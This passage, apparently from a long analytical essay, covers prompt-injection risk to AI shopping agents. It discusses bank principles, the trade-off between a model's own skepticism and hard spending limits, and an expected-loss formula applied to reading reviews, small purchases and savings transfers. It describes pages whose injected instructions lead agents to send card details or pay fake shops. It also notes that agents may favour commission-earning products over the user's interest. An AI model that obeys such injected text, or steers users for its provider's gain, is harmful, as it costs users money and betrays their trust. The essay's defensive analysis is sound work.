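The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* criticizes the comparison between prompt injection and scams. People can learn to resist phishing, which exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, but prompt injection exploits the way language models work, so developers have to fix it. The Decoder thinks the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least makes the agent's failures seem acceptable because people fall for scams too. It doubts that agents can safely handle banking or automated shopping until developers fix the flaw.

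The objection is largely right for page A. A person who reads a stranger's command to send card details elsewhere knows that the stranger has no authority over them, while a model may lose track of whose words it is reading. The comparison with people is fair for page B, because a shopper and an agent reading "official outlet" both lack information about who owns the shop.

The complaint about responsibility also applies more to OpenAI's December advice than to its customer-service comparison. An employer that limits refunds takes the burden off the worker. Likewise, a developer that limits payments shouldn't need to rely on users to check every request.

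### What the banks want

Six banks warned about shopping agents in a joint paper published on September 22, 2026. According to *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they wrote that the technology is moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections, and that agents may steer users toward payment methods with weaker protection. The banks plan to discuss their proposals with policymakers.

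PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) lists the six banks as ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. The banks warn that criminals could impersonate agents or merchants, and that liability for mistakes is unclear. Their paper doesn't choose between skeptical models and limits. According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), they want consumers to control what an agent is authorized to do, providers to receive only the data they need, and records to document the customer's instructions and intent. They also want liability to fall where the risks and errors enter the transaction.

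These principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the group plans another paper on how to implement them. Until then, a phrase like "control of authorizations" could mean an exact cap or a settings page.

The banks raise one problem that neither a skeptical model nor a cap would solve. Even an agent that is very hard for outsiders to deceive may fail to serve the user, because it may favor products that earn its provider a higher commission or cost the provider less in computing to recommend.

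### Three positions and their difficulties

**One option is to rely mainly on the model.** The best argument for this is that many harms depend on what a page means and what the user wants, which ordinary code can't judge. Models are getting better at judging both. An improvement in the model also applies to every task at once, without a rule that blocks unknown but honest shops. People already send a sensible friend on errands without a list of permitted shops, and OpenAI's stated goal is an agent that deserves the same trust.

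The main difficulty is that nobody can tell the user the most they could lose, even if the model's average judgment improves. Developers may also choose a cheaper model for the small errands that people delegate most often. When a fake shop copies the real one, even an excellent model needs evidence from outside the page.

**Protection should come mainly from limits.** A limit holds however persuasive the page is, so its designer doesn't have to predict what attackers will write. Other people can also inspect and test it. Since a model's errors may never disappear, David C advises deciding in advance what an attacker who controlled the model could do, and making that tolerable.

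The most reliable limits remove what makes the agent useful. Lockdown Mode can turn off live browsing, without which a browsing agent is only a chatbot. CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA keep more of the agent's abilities, but agents using them still fail many tasks that an unrestricted agent completes. David C relays a rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule works well for an email assistant, but taken literally, it would stop an agent from buying anything after reading a shop's page, because the shop has no right to spend the user's money.

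**Limits should bound the worst case, and the model's judgment should handle what remains.** At the refund desk, the software caps the refund and the worker decides whether the customer's story is plausible. The cap applies whatever the story is, so the worker doesn't have to be right every time. OpenAI in March and David C both end up near this position, though OpenAI puts more of its effort into the model and David C starts with the code.

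It doesn't say how tight the limits should be, and it lets each party assume that another is covering the remaining harms. The developer can point to the card's cap, the bank can point to the user's approval, and the user may believe that the agent checked the shop. The banks' proposal to assign liability where the error enters would help, but the error enters at the fake shop on page B, whose owner won't pay. Someone still has to decide how to divide the loss between an agent that believed the page and a payment company that accepted the merchant.

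### An expected-loss formula

A rough calculation can show how tight a limit should be, or how suspicious a model should be. The average loss per task is

L = q·p·m + (1 − q)·f·v

| Symbol | Meaning | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of tasks in which the agent meets a page that could deceive it | Fraudsters' activity, removal of fake shops, merchant allowlists |
| p | Probability that such a page succeeds | Training, classifiers and other checks that rely on judgment |
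| m | Average loss when it succeeds | Caps, single-use cards, sessions without a log-in |
| f | Share of honest tasks that the protections block or spoil | Any protection, if it is too strict |
| v | Value the user loses when an honest task fails | The task and how easily the user can do it another way |

The product q·p·m is the loss from deception, and (1 − q)·f·v is the loss from blocking honest tasks. Suppose that q is 1%, p is 50% and m is $120. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements. Deception then costs

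0.01 × 0.5 × $120 = $0.60 per task.

Halving p or halving m saves $0.30. If honest tasks are worth $10 and the new protection blocks 3% of them, the user loses 0.99 × 0.03 × $10, which is also about $0.30. A protection that halves successful deceptions can therefore be worthless to the user if it stops one honest errand in 33. More generally, a change that lowers p by Δp and raises f by Δf is worthwhile if

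q·Δp·m > (1 − q)·Δf·v

With q at 1% and m at $120, lowering p from 8.0% to 1.4%, as Anthropic reports, saves about 8 cents per task. By the same condition, the safeguards are worth having if they spoil fewer than about 0.8% of honest $10 tasks. Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate in its announcement, so it's unclear whether they meet this threshold.

For a purchase, p and m aren't interchangeable, although they look that way in the formula. If an agent is buying a $105 shoe, a $60 cap would halve m but also block the purchase, which raises f to nearly 100%. Lowering a card's limit from $3,000 to $120, however, barely affects a user who wasn't going to spend more than that. If the whole $3,000 was at risk, that change reduces the average loss from $15.00 to $0.60.

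Limits should first remove every power the task doesn't need, because that lowers m with little downside. Once the spending cap is close to the price of the purchase, tightening it further mostly blocks honest purchases. To reduce the loss further, the agent has to encounter fewer fake shops or judge them better.

### Where the average misleads

The formula treats q as fixed, but fraudsters choose how many fake shops to build. If p rose from 50% to 75% and nothing else changed, the loss from deception would rise from $0.60 to $0.90. If the higher returns also attracted enough fraudsters to double q to 2%, the loss would be $1.80. Good defenses are likewise more valuable than the formula implies, because they make some fraudsters give up. Fraudsters respond to the average agent rather than to a single user's careful one, so this benefit comes mostly from what large developers do for everyone.

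As more agents shop, a page that deceives them becomes worth more to its author. John Lewis, a British retailer, told Reuters that AI agents' share of its searches had grown from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry, reported in August 2026 that the industry was investing heavily in verifying agents while leaving a gap in verifying merchants. Verifying agents can reduce some kinds of fraud, but it does little to change q for a user whose honest agent meets a fake shop.

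Opening more pages in a task also raises q. If one page in a thousand is hostile, an agent meets a hostile page in about 1% of tasks that involve 10 pages and about 5% of tasks that involve 50. An agent that compares many shops to find the lowest price is therefore at more risk than one that goes directly to a shop the user knows.

The value of p is just as uncertain. The Decoder cites an Anthropic result in which targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 30% of the time, compared with 1.4% in Anthropic's browser test. A gap that large must come from different attackers or different ways of counting. Both figures concern injected instructions, so neither gives a value of p for page B.

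Some harms, such as those from a stolen home address or an unsafe pill, have no maximum to put in for m, because a spending cap doesn't limit them. The law may not limit a user's financial losses either. CBA, the US Consumer Bankers Association, warns that the federal limit on consumers' liability for unauthorized transactions may not apply when someone has given an agent their card or credentials, so the consumer could be liable for the agent's mistakes. CBA represents banks, which would otherwise bear more of those losses, but a user shouldn't assume that a legal cap exists until the rules are clearer. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, leaves open how the deterministic requirements of payment law can hold when the system giving the instructions isn't deterministic.

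Average losses also don't show how severe a rare loss can be. A 1-in-200 chance of losing $120 and a 1-in-40,000 chance of losing $24,000 both cost $0.60 on average. But for someone with $25,000, losing $24,000 would be far more than 200 times as bad as losing $120. Economists often represent this by valuing wealth on a logarithmic scale, where each dollar lost matters more than the one before. On that scale, avoiding the small risk is worth about $0.60 to this person, and avoiding the large one is worth about $2.00.

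Another distortion is that a developer that minimizes only its own losses will allow more deception than the formula recommends. The developer sees a blocked honest purchase right away, because the user complains or stops using the agent. A successful deception may show up weeks later on a card statement, and the user or the bank may bear the loss.

### Reading reviews, buying a $20 item and moving savings

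The numbers in this table are again illustrative. The main danger differs by task. An agent reading reviews may obey an injected instruction and place an order through a logged-in shop account. An agent buying a $20 phone case may pay a fake shop, and one moving savings may send the money to a criminal's account.

| Task | q | p | m | Average loss from deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading reviews while logged in to a shop | 1% | 2% | $400 | $0.08 |
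| Buying a $20 item with a $25 single-use card | 1% | 50% | $25 | $0.125 |
| Moving $20,000 of savings | 0.01% | 5% | $20,000 | $0.10 |

**Reading reviews.** The agent doesn't need an account, a card or the user's address to read public reviews. Logging it out reduces the $400 to zero and rarely interferes with the task, so this limit is worth having even if attacks are very rare. Payment controls don't stop false reviews, so protection against them depends almost entirely on the model's skepticism. The model has to notice that twenty reviews repeat the same phrases, or that a "comparison" site recommends only one seller.

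ConsumerAffairs suggests using an agent only for research if the service doesn't offer purchase approvals and firm spending limits. The user then still decides what to buy and has time to check. Many people already seem to limit agents this way. In a PYMNTS survey, half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with the help of AI, but only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent shop and pay.

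For a $20 purchase, a $25 single-use card leaves room for shipping and stops later charges. An allowlist that prevented every fraud would save at most the average loss of 12.5 cents. If it also blocked 10% of honest purchases, each worth $5 to the user, it would cost about 50 cents. Asking for approval isn't clearly worthwhile either, because at $15 an hour a minute of the user's attention costs 25 cents, twice the average loss.

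So the card's limit and the agent's own judgment are a reasonable combination for buying a phone case. ConsumerAffairs advises approving every purchase, which is better when the possible harm exceeds the price, as with medicine, or when a seller wants unusual personal data. The monthly total also needs a cap. Fifty such purchases would lose $6.25 on average, but an agent tricked into buying repeatedly could lose much more if it can get new cards freely.

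Judged by average loss alone, having the agent move $20,000 in savings looks slightly safer than having it buy the phone case. If making the transfer personally takes ten minutes, which the user values at $5, delegating seems the obvious choice because it saves $5 for an average loss of 10 cents. Even on the logarithmic scale, the risk costs someone with $25,000 only about 20 cents.

But that result depends on a 1-in-200,000 chance of a successful theft, which nobody has measured and which fraudsters would have a strong incentive to raise. A 50% chance of taking $25 justifies spending up to $12.50 on an attempt, whereas a 5% chance of taking $20,000 justifies up to $1,000. If the chance of theft rose to 1 in 4,000, the average loss would equal the $5 that the user saved. A hard limit on savings therefore makes sense even for users who aren't unusually afraid of large losses, because they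 can't know the probability of theft and a large prize raises it.

The limit causes the user little inconvenience here because they know the destination in advance. The bank can allow the agent to transfer money only between the user's own accounts, and require the user to add any new payee in the bank's app. At worst, money then ends up in the wrong one of the user's accounts. NatWest's *Agentic payments* similarly describes agents that act "within predefined permissions and boundaries".

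If the user instead asks the agent to find the best interest rate and move the money there, the destination comes from web pages, and page B becomes a fake bank with $20,000 at stake. The agent can compare rates while logged out. Before opening an account, the user can look the bank up in an official register, such as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of insured banks, by going to the regulator's own address instead of following a link from the agent. The user then makes the first transfer personally. David C's advice applies directly to an agent with unrestricted access to the savings account, because few people could tolerate the remaining risk.
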